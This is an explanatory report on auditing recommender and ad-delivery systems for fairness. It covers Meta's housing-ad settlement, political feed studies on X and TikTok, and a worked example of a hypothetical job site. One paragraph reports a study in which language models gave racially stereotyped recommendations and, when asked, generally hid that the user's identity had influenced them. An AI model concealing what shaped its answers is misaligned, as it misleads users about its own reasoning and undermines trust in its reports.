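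The complainants said the French decision appeared to be the first in which a European regulator found that a social media algorithm discriminates by gender, although the Dutch institute had reached much the same conclusion eight months earlier. Nobody can appeal against a Dutch opinion of this kind, but either side can take the dispute to court. Bureau Clara Wichmann's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), presents the ruling as proof that people can hold platforms legally accountable. The next project in the report's chapter on data and power concerns hate speech against politicians, not a lawsuit over job ads.

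In the roughly three years from the first ads to the French decision, two public bodies found discrimination, but neither required Meta to fix it.

### Political exposure on X and TikTok

Politicians and news outlets are providers too, and several recent studies have asked whether platforms give one side more exposure. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X before the 2024 American election. New accounts that followed nobody got a default feed that leaned right. This is a useful check on what new users see first, but few people keep an account that follows nobody.

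Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues studied TikTok during the same campaign in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). They ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks with accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did.

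The gap remained when the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, so the popularity of Republican videos doesn't seem to fully explain it. The researchers couldn't observe everything TikTok's algorithm uses, such as how long real people watched each video, so the study shows a skew in what these accounts saw but not its cause.

Test accounts can't show whether such a skew changes users' opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions, including policy priorities and views of the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

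That asymmetry may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election, and found no significant change in political attitudes. But they only switched the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found little effect when they did that. On X, people who used the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after they left it. A study that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in platform, political context and year.

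Researchers also disagree about whether changing the feed affects hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that it could, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They gave 1,256 volunteers an extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension showed people more or fewer of them. This changed feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

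The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Replacing the whole algorithm changes the ranking of many kinds of post at once, and the effects may offset each other, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Their experiment shows how ranking can affect people, but it doesn't measure whether X favours a party.

### When the recommender is a chatbot

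People increasingly ask chatbots what to watch, where to study or which jobs to apply for. One kind of audit is very easy to run on a chatbot, because an auditor can repeat a request and change only what the user says about themselves. To test a chatbot on Ferrywork, for example, a researcher could ask many times for ten suitable jobs, giving the same experience each time but mentioning being a woman in half of the requests. The researcher would have to repeat each version many times because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

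For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked several popular language models for recommendations, either stating the user's race or hinting at it. They covered four American racial groups. In both cases, the recommendations shifted towards racial stereotypes. When the researchers asked whether the user's identity had influenced the answer, the models' replies generally hid that it had.

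This is compatible with Rampisela and colleagues' finding that removing personal attributes from the prompt mostly made little difference to the lists' quality and fairness scores, because a list can change completely while its scores stay the same. If a chatbot replaced three relevant engineering jobs with three relevant teaching jobs whenever the user was a woman, its average quality score wouldn't change. An auditor of a chatbot should therefore compare the recommended items as well as the lists' scores.

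A change in the answer can be fair. Someone who mentions their religion when asking for a place to worship wants the answer to reflect it. The test is most informative when the stated trait should be irrelevant, as gender should be when a qualified engineer asks for job recommendations.

### Why outside results can mislead

Test accounts behave more simply than people do. Emma might click on the first posting every morning, whereas a real job seeker might ignore the site for a week and then read 40 postings in an evening. Solarova and colleagues cite research showing that account settings, session length and the way auditors divide users into groups can change an audit's conclusion. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing several kinds of behaviour and publishing all the results. If the gap between Emma and Thomas appears only when both click on the first posting, the finding is fragile.

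Platforms can also stop an audit. Most prohibit experimental accounts, as Imana and colleagues note, and some have obstructed researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' browsers, saying the researchers had broken its rules on gathering data. Ad tests are harder to block because the auditor is a paying customer who follows the normal rules, but buying the ads is expensive. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 and several months on their test, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000. Few groups could afford to repeat such a test every month.

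A company might recognise an auditor and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Scripted accounts are fairly easy to recognise because they click at regular intervals and have no friends on the platform. None of the studies of X or TikTok described here found that a platform had treated auditors differently, but test accounts alone would be unlikely to reveal it. Comparing the test accounts' recommendations with lists donated by real users is a better check.

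Outside auditors can have their own interests too. Campaigners need striking results to win attention, and the Dutch complaint quoted two of the most lopsided ads. Like an in-house audit, an uninvited one deserves more trust if the auditors choose the comparisons in advance and publish every result. Imana and colleagues published the delivery figures for all their ads, including the LinkedIn ads that showed no skew.

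### What Article 40 has changed

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from the largest platforms. Under the first, platforms must give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. The second route covers data that only the company has. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project's purpose, independence and security. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

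The first route led mainly to disputes in its early years. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and the fine showed that a platform can't use its terms to override the law.

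The second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. It could matter more for fairness, because public data doesn't show who saw a post or an ad. A researcher studying LinkedIn could ask how many times it showed each job to women and to men, instead of inferring gender from North Carolina counties. The request would have to concern a systemic risk in the EU, which can include discrimination.

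This kind of access makes an audit less independent in one respect, because the researcher has to trust the figures the platform supplies. If LinkedIn reported that it showed similar jobs equally to women and men, a researcher could still check that with a few hundred dollars' worth of paired ads. Ferrywork is too small for Article 40 to apply, so anyone auditing it without its help will need volunteers, invented job seekers or an advertising budget.

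## Fixing a disparity and checking that the fix works

Ferrywork shows 8 management postings per 100 to women and 12 to men. Its engineers should find out where the gap comes from before they try to fix it. The company could raise the women's figure immediately by adding management postings to some lists, but if that doesn't address the cause, the gap may come back when the model retrains, or the change may harm another group.

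### Finding the step where the gap arises

A disparity can come from the training data, which may reflect past prejudice or contain too little about one group. Retrieval may leave suitable postings out of the pool, or the scoring model may rate them too low. Ordering rules, such as filters and paid promotion, may remove them or push them down. Users may also respond differently to the same list, and their responses are then used as training data.

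An auditor can start by calculating the disparity after each step of a funnel, a series of steps that fewer people complete each time, such as registering, applying and getting a job. Su and Saint-Jacques (2021) propose such a measure for LinkedIn's products, the funnel survival ratio, in *Measuring Equity*. They combine it with coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad categories and compares only those in the same category. Ferrywork could match women and men by occupation and bands of experience, so that it doesn't attribute to its software differences that existed before anyone used the site.

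| Management postings per 100, for matched job seekers | Women | Men | Ratio | Change in ratio at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All live postings in their field and area | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.00 | |
| The 500 retrieved | 10.5 | 11.0 | 0.95 | × 0.95 |
| The ten with the highest scores | 8.2 | 11.7 | 0.70 | × 0.73 |
| The list after filters and paid promotion | 8.0 | 12.0 | 0.67 | × 0.95 |

Most of this gap arises when the model scores the postings. The model may still be predicting applications correctly, in which case the cause is the choice of objective. If scoring the same 500 postings by the chance of an interview barely changes the ratio, the engineers should look for another explanation, such as a penalty for career breaks.

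### Why testing one component at a time misses causes

Engineers often test a suspect component by switching it off and seeing what changes, but this can fail when components overlap. Suppose Ferrywork's search tool for recruiters finds people by two routes, one that matches job titles and one that looks for profiles like those of past hires. Both rank people with career breaks low, and either can fill the whole pool. If the engineers switch off one route, the other fills the pool with much the same people, and most mothers are still missing. Switching off one route at a time therefore makes each seem harmless, although together they keep mothers out.

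In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests miss a cause. They built recommenders with nine retrieval routes and a ranking model, using public data on films, beauty products and online shopping. For 258,809 cases in which a user had later chosen a particular item, they asked which routes had put the item in that user's top ten or kept it out. They ran all 512 combinations of routes for each user, or 1,024 in a version where they could also switch off a quota rule. After each change they rebuilt the pool and ranked it again, because removing one route affects every later step.

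In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. Switching off a route that had never retrieved the film made no difference, and neither did switching off three other routes. But when all four were off, the film rose to sixth place, because the first route had been helping competing films into the pool. Li and colleagues count a route as responsible if switching it off changes the result, either alone or after other changes that leave the result the same.

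By this definition, testing one component at a time found 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the dataset and design. Trying 128 random combinations for each component found 71% to 94% of them, so engineers who can't run every combination can still find most of the responsible components.

However, the definition is broad enough to include many components that would be poor targets for a repair. A component scores 1 if it matters by itself and 0.25 if three others must be switched off first, and the average score of responsible components was between 0.15 and 0.27. In 90% to 98% of the cases where an item was missing, no combination of switches brought it back, so the explanation lay outside the components that Li and colleagues tested, for instance in the ranking model. They also studied single items in reconstructed systems rather than gaps between groups. Ferrywork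 could adapt the method by recalculating the women's and men's figures for each combination, which would take only 16 runs for four suspect components.

### Choosing where to intervene

| Place | Possible repair at Ferrywork | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect more examples of women's careers | Slow, and more data may contain the same prejudice |
| Retrieval | Reserve part of the pool for management postings | No effect if the model then scores them last |
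| Scoring | Predict interviews instead of applications | Employers' prejudice may affect who gets interviews |
| Ordering | Set a minimum share for each group | Leaves the fault in the model and requires group labels |
| User choices | Let job seekers ask for management jobs | Helps only those who use the option |

Reordering the finished list appeals to companies because it works with almost any model. In 2019, Geyik and colleagues described how LinkedIn did this in its search for job candidates. Each gender's target share of the list was its share of the qualified people who matched the search. The software filled the list from the top, normally taking the remaining person with the highest score. If a group was about to fall below its target, the software took that group's highest-scoring remaining member instead.

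With a target of 50%, this method would make Ferrywork's list of warehouse managers alternate between men and women, but the exposure ratio would rise only from 0.75 to 0.80. In LinkedIn's live test, the number of searches with representative results rose almost threefold with no harm to the company's business metrics, and LinkedIn then introduced the change for all its recruiters. However, representation in a list isn't the same as getting a job. As with any eligible-pool baseline, the result also depended on who counted as qualified.

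Engineers have to measure the fairness of the final list, whichever part of the system they change, because a system made of fair components isn't necessarily fair as a whole (a theoretical result by Dwork and Ilvento, cited by Imana and colleagues). For example, a retrieval step that gives women an equal pool of job postings achieves little if an employer can pay to show its postings mainly to men.

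### How Meta came to change its housing ads

Meta's repair of its housing ads is unusually well documented because a court supervised it. ProPublica first reported in 2016 that Meta's ad settings let housing advertisers exclude people by race. An official at the US housing department filed a complaint in August 2018, and the department charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the case, but then negotiated with the government for three years.

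The government sued on 21 June 2022 and filed the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with the court on the same day. The complaint covered both the options Meta gave advertisers for choosing an audience and the algorithms that decided who in that audience saw an ad. Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build a system that would bring each ad's actual audience closer to its eligible one. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

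Meta denied any wrongdoing and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to what the government described. It said it settled to avoid a lawsuit. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Meta's earlier system was illegal. It also didn't set the most important number, which was how much the new system should reduce disparities. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree on that, or the settlement would lapse.

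### The formula and its targets

For each group, the settlement compares two shares:

Eligible ratio = the group's share of all ads that eligible users saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days

Delivery ratio = the group's share of the times this ad appeared

Eligible users are those who fit the advertiser's chosen audience and saw at least one ad of any kind in those 30 days. The baseline weights each user by the number of ads they saw. If an audience is half women, but the women saw an average of 600 ads that month and the men 400, the eligible ratio for women is 60%. This weighting reasonably accounts for who is online, but people who rarely open Facebook have little effect on the baseline.

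The measure of disparity, which the settlement calls variance, is:

Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For gender, the groups are women and men. For race they are Black, Hispanic, white and other users, and Meta estimates race with a version of BISG. The result is the share of an ad's appearances that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. For example:

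| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 12% | 13% | 65% | 10% |
| Difference | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%, and the ad meets the settlement's looser limit. But Black users got only 60% of their eligible share. Dividing that by the figure for white users gives an adjusted ratio of 0.51, far below four-fifths. An ad could pass even if it was never shown to a group that made up 10% of the eligible audience. Variance is therefore a weak protection for small groups, and an auditor should report each group's figures separately.

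The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit, rather than requiring every ad to pass. The targets rose in stages. The table covers ads that appeared more than 1,000 times.

| Ads within the limit | First target | Final target | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
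| Gender, up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets applied to a wider set of ads, those that appeared at least 300 times. Ads below that number had no target.

### How Meta changes who sees an ad

Meta's Variance Reduction System works by changing what an ad bids for each user. Whenever someone opens Facebook, the ads that could appear compete in an auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula:

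Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user acts + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click on a housing ad, Meta estimates a 3% chance that a particular user will click, and the quality score is 0.02. The ad's total is 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, so it loses to a rival ad with a total of 0.09. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25, the total rises to 0.095 and the housing ad wins. For users in a group that has already seen the ad more than its share, the system can lower the bid instead.

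The system starts measuring variance once an ad is running. A model then decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each user. It receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's recorded gender or estimated race. This protects privacy, though the summary must presumably contain some information related to gender and race for the adjustments to work. Advertisers don't learn which bids the system changed or what the changes cost them.

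### What the paid reviewer could check

Under the settlement, an outside reviewer had to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse and paid it, with the government's consent. The government could have rejected the choice and proposed another firm, and the court would have decided if the two sides disagreed. The reviewer could ask for any information it considered necessary, and the court could settle disputes over those requests. As written, these terms gave Meta less control over its reviewer than platforms have over their auditors under the Digital Services Act.

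In practice the review was narrow. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse, the reviewer, totals by group, and Guidehouse put them into the variance formula. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the October report, found a difference of 0.0% between its results and Meta's on every target. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves, because Guidehouse didn't have access to the data behind them. Instead, it used synthetic data for ten days of ad deliveries to test how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added random noise for privacy.

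Even so, the tests were useful, because Guidehouse's questions to Meta about the results exposed a fault in Meta's software. In the previous winter's data, the software had often drawn smaller samples of eligible users than it should have. Guidehouse reported that only 89.8% of samples reached three quarters of the requested size. It calculated that the small samples could not have changed the verdict, although the margin was fairly thin. Of the ads that had appeared at least 300 times, 81.3% met the looser limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

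Guidehouse also found that the results depended on how certain an estimate of race had to be before Meta used it. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because other organisations use the same one. That is a weak reason, and comparing the estimates with self-reported race in a sample would have been a better check.

### What independent tests found

The reviewer ran no ads, so for two years nobody outside Meta had tested the system on real ads. Imana and colleagues did this in 2025 by adapting their earlier paired-ad method. In each pair, they ran the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once undeclared. Meta forbids undeclared housing ads, so they used non-housing ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They tested the six ads for two attributes (race and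 gender) with three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race: variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Race: variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Gender: variance below 5% | 15 of 18 | Lower still in some cases |

The system clearly changed who saw the ads, but it is less certain how close it came to Meta's actual baseline. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging results from all the ads that ran with the system on. If the system had pushed every ad too far in the same direction, the estimate would have shifted in that direction too, hiding the error.

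With the system on, each ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. These figures largely reflect the same effect, because each ad had a fixed budget. The two versions of each ad used different audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore explain some of the difference within a single pair, but it is less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs. The ads were small and ran for only a day, and the system took a few hours to have any effect, so the results for a long campaign could be different.

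Meta had also promised to extend the system to employment and credit ads. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* quotes Roy Austin, then its vice president of civil rights, announcing this in January 2023. To test the promise, Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label with three audiences:

| How they declared the ad | Black users' share of appearances |
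|---|---|
| Undeclared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit labels made little difference, and variance stayed above 10%. This was one ad in one state, so it doesn't show how the system treats most job ads. But Meta had published no targets for these categories, and nobody could say that it had missed one. The contrast with housing suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the technology, which was supposedly the same. (In January 2025 Meta replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products, according to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, so these results may not apply to the new one.)

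### How an ad system could meet the targets without helping anyone

The settlement bases the variance on how many times an ad is shown, so if a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating the variance from the number of different people reached in each group instead.

The targets also count every ad equally, so a platform could meet them without correcting its largest ads. For race, up to 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 American political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all appearances. Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones, and there is no evidence that Meta left out its largest ads. A reviewer could easily check by calculating coverage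 separately for small and large ads.

Finally, the targets allow levelling down, which means closing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a housing ad reaches 600 white and 400 Black users from an evenly split audience. The system could equalize these figures by showing the ad to only 400 white users, but then 200 fewer people would see it, with no increase among Black users.

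Something similar happened in the tests. The hair-product ad normally reached more Black users than white users and more women than men. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on. In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a matching increase in the other. The same mechanism controls ads for flats and mortgages, and missing those can do people more harm than missing a hair-product ad.

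Levelling down makes a better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone in the other group. When Ferrywork moves a woman from fifth to fourth place in a search, a man has to move down. This isn't levelling down, because she gains the attention he loses. Whether the change is fair depends on the baseline, but it is easier to defend than levelling down.

A company might argue that equality has value even when nobody gains, because the better-off group had an unfair advantage. This argument is somewhat persuasive when people compete for one thing. If 600 white and 400 Black users hear about the same flat, reducing the white figure to 400 improves each Black user's chance of getting it. The argument is much weaker for a university course with open places or a mortgage available to anyone who qualifies. Auditors should therefore check whether the opportunity is scarce before treating a fall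 in the better-off group's numbers as harmless.

### A cheaper repair

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person reached.

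Fairness therefore didn't require the extra cost of Meta's system, at least for small ads. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a model that changes bids in secret. But equal spending doesn't guarantee equal exposure, because some groups cost more to reach, and the number of campaigns grows quickly with each extra attribute. Housing advertisers also couldn't split the budget this way themselves, since they aren't allowed to choose an audience by race or gender. Meta would have to divide the money using its own estimates of race. That would use race more explicitly than its current design, which keeps the estimates out of decisions about individual users, and it might attract legal challenges that the current design avoids.

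Meta could instead keep its system and add a rule that an ad's total appearances must not fall. Earlier simulations cited by Imana and colleagues found that interventions in ad delivery risk levelling down without such a rule. Meta could also absorb some of the cost by charging advertisers less when it raises their bids. The settlement required neither measure. Meta can fairly say that it did what it agreed to, and the independent tests support this for housing ads.

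### After the court's oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta no longer has a court-ordered duty to run the system or pay a reviewer.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Public information became scarce well before the deadline. Reviews were due every four months, but in January 2026 the Justice Department's page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), was still dated 24 January 2025. The reviews may have continued without the page being updated. Meta's advertising rules in August 2026 still required advertisers to declare housing ads and limited how they could choose an audience, according to ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*. Those rules apply to advertisers, so Meta could keep them while changing how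 it delivers the ads.

Researchers could rerun the 2025 tests without Meta's permission, for about $40 a pair, to see whether declaring that an ad is for housing still changes its audience.

### What a follow-up audit should measure

Suppose Ferrywork tries two repairs. In one, it hides some management postings from men. In the other, it ranks postings by the predicted chance of an interview. Assume each management posting still has a 0.6% chance of leading to an interview.

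| | Before | Hide postings from men | Predict interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management postings per 100 shown to women | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Management postings per 100 shown to men | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Management interviews per 10,000 postings shown to women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Management interviews per 10,000 postings shown to men | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Both repairs pass the limit of 0.8, and the ratios are almost the same. Only the separate figures reveal that the first repair does nothing for women. The audit should therefore measure:

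1. The original disparity, with the same groups, baseline and limit as before. If the company wants to change any of these, it should report both versions.
2. Each group's own result, before and after. Any fall needs an explanation.
3. The number of different people reached. Ferrywork could meet its target by showing the same few women dozens of management postings and the rest none.
4. The results for large and small cases separately. A repair might work for employers with three postings and fail for those with three hundred.
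5. What people gain in the end, such as interviews. The extra postings may suit women less well, in which case the 0.6% would fall.
6. What the repair displaced. Each list has only ten places, so three more management postings per 100 mean three fewer of something else, and those might have been more useful.
7. Other groups, including those that intersect. A repair for women might help only women without children.
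8. Who pays, whether through higher prices, worse recommendations or lower profits.

Ferrywork should run the old and new rankings at the same time and assign job seekers to them at random, because a difference between last month and this month may simply mean that employers posted more management jobs. Random assignment works well for measuring what people see, but less well for measuring interviews. An employer that interviews five people for a job may choose a woman assigned to the new ranking over a woman assigned to the old one, and that would show up in the results as a gain for women. Assigning whole cities instead of individuals would reduce this problem, since most people compete for jobs near home, but Ferrywork would need many cities to get a clear result.

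The people who designed the repair shouldn't be the only ones to check it. At Meta, Guidehouse verified the variance figures but received no data on costs, so it couldn't have found that the ads reached fewer people. Ferrywork's auditor should get all eight measurements, including those the company never promised to improve.

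## How often to audit, and what to watch in between

Suppose Ferrywork's repair works, and in March its auditor confirms that women see 11 management postings per 100 and men see 12. By June the company will have retrained the model three times, employers will have posted different jobs, and many job seekers will have found work and left, so the March result may no longer hold.

Some audit results go out of date. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated tests that other researchers had begun more than three and a half years before (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). In the original tests, following an account had the strongest effect on later recommendations, but in the new ones, watching a video for longer did. The team repeated some of the new tests soon afterwards and got much the same results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. TikTok's algorithm may not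 be the only cause, though, because the follow button didn't seem to work on the website that the test accounts used. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the site had changed and the team had to rewrite the code.

### How a small gap can grow

A feedback loop can widen a gap even if nobody changes the system's design. Suppose that women are half of the people in Ferrywork's recruiters' search but get 45% of the exposure. The odds are 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82, which is also the exposure ratio because the groups are the same size. In a toy model, each retraining raises the odds to the power 1.2:

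New odds = (old odds)^1.2

| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of exposure | 45% | 44% | 41% | 38% | 22% |
| Exposure ratio | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The search meets a limit of 0.8 at first but fails it after one retraining. If Ferrywork audited once a year, its next audit would come after 12 retrainings, when women's share would be 14%.

The exponent of 1.2 is invented. The model assumes that the loop is equally strong at every retraining, that nobody joins, leaves or intervenes, and that nothing else affects exposure. With an exponent of 1, the gap would stay the same, and with 0.8, women's share would recover to 48% after five retrainings.

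### What simulations and real systems show

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* argues that recommenders naturally tend towards unfairness and need continual correction. Some simulations support this. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) trained three algorithms on real film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. They simulated users choosing from the recommendations, retrained the algorithms on those choices and repeated the process 20 times. With all three algorithms, popular films became more dominant, and women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network that suggests new contacts. Members of the majority group began with 30% more connections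 than the minority and ended with 60% more.

Other simulations suggest that the result depends on the algorithm. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds with Last.fm data. With one algorithm, local artists' share of recommendations ended about 40% below their share of users' original listening, while with two others it barely changed. But one of those two altered the mix of countries in individual listeners' histories more than almost any other algorithm, so a steady average can hide large changes for individuals.

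A feedback loop can also narrow a gap between groups. In *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021), moving male artists down seven places in each ranking raised women's share of recommendations by almost two percentage points over 20 rounds. The model needed less correction as it learned from the new listening data. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.9%. However, Ferraro and colleagues assumed that listeners play everything the system recommends. If people skipped the unfamiliar artists, the model would learn less from the change.

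Short trials can give the wrong answer. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a network that suggests friends of friends. The suggestions first made the number of connections per person more equal, then less equal, and the effect persisted after the suggestions stopped.

Long-term evidence from real platforms is scarce and mixed. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel found that users at every level of popularity benefited from Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, introduced in 2010, but the most popular gained the most. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Flickr and Tumblr in which recommended links favoured popular users less than the links people formed on their own. Both studies compared users by popularity, not by gender or race, so neither shows how fast a gap like Ferrywork's would grow.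 The company could estimate its own exponent by comparing the odds before and after several retrainings.

### Calendar audits and triggered audits

A scheduled audit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it can catch slow drift. But if Ferrywork changes its ranking the day after an audit, nobody will examine the change until the next audit. Audits triggered by events such as ranking changes cover this gap.

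Even a small change may deserve an audit. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, describe how Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016 and later gave them five times the weight of a "like" in its ranking. Critics said the heavier weighting spread misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it.

The weakness of triggers is that a team in a hurry to launch can call any change minor. Ferrywork should therefore list its triggers in advance:

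- a new model design, objective or type of input
- a launch in another country or line of work
- a group of users that grows by more than a quarter in three months
- three similar complaints in a month, or one about serious harm
- a monitoring alert that isn't due to faulty data

A reasonable schedule would combine both kinds of audit.

| When | What Ferrywork checks | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
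| Every week | Exposure by gender and age in both lists | Postings, filters and paid promotion change between retrainings |
| Before each monthly model goes live | The same figures, calculated on stored searches | The company can still keep the old model |
| Every three months | A full audit of management postings and older job seekers, including interviews | Hiring takes weeks, so monthly interview figures would be incomplete |
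| Every six months | Mothers and fathers in the recruiters' search | Ferrywork deletes the survey answers after each round, so it has to ask again |
| Every year | An outside audit, and a review of the categories, baselines and limits | Laws and complaints change, and staff may share blind spots |
| After a trigger | The categories that the event could affect, before launch if possible | Waiting for the next fixed date would prolong any harm |

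These intervals are judgements, and Ferrywork should shorten them if its gaps grow from one retraining to the next. Yearly audits like those under the Digital Services Act, or reviews every four months like Meta's, would be too infrequent on their own for a model that retrains every month.

### Control charts

Each week, Ferrywork should track each group's exposure as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone can't reveal levelling down. It should also track how often recruiters contact each group's members, and each group's share of the retrieved pool, which helps to locate a problem. A sudden rise in the number of people without a group label may mean that the data is faulty.

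A control chart separates unusual results from ordinary variation. Suppose that over 20 stable weeks the exposure ratio for older job seekers averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average, which here gives 0.84 and 0.96. A result outside the limits triggers an alert. If the weekly results are independent and follow a bell curve, chance alone will cause an alert about once in 370 weeks. With 12 charts, though, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 80%.

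The chart detects only changes, so a ratio that stayed at 0.70 would never trigger an alert. The software must also compare each result with the fairness limit of 0.8. Ferrywork should keep the original average fixed, because if it recalculated the average every month, a slow decline would lower the chart's limits too.

If the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.88, this chart would take about 44 weeks on average to trigger an alert. A cumulative sum chart would detect the same fall in about ten weeks, without raising more false alarms. Each week, the software subtracts the ratio from 0.89 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. It sends an alert when the total reaches 0.10.

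### Testing repeatedly without too many false alarms

If an auditor tests a fair system every week on new data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing all the data collected so far each week lowers the risk, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests.

A sequential test lets the auditor check as often as they like, because it requires stronger evidence from the start. Suppose the auditor matches equal numbers of women and men and draws management postings at random from their lists. If the site treats both groups alike, half of the draws will come from women's lists. With the original gap of 8 to 12, 40% would. The test then works as follows:

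1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each posting from a woman's list, multiply the score by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5).
3. For each posting from a man's list, multiply it by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5).
4. Send an alert if the score reaches 20.

If the draws are independent, a fair system has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. With a real gap of 8 to 12, the test would need about 150 postings on average.

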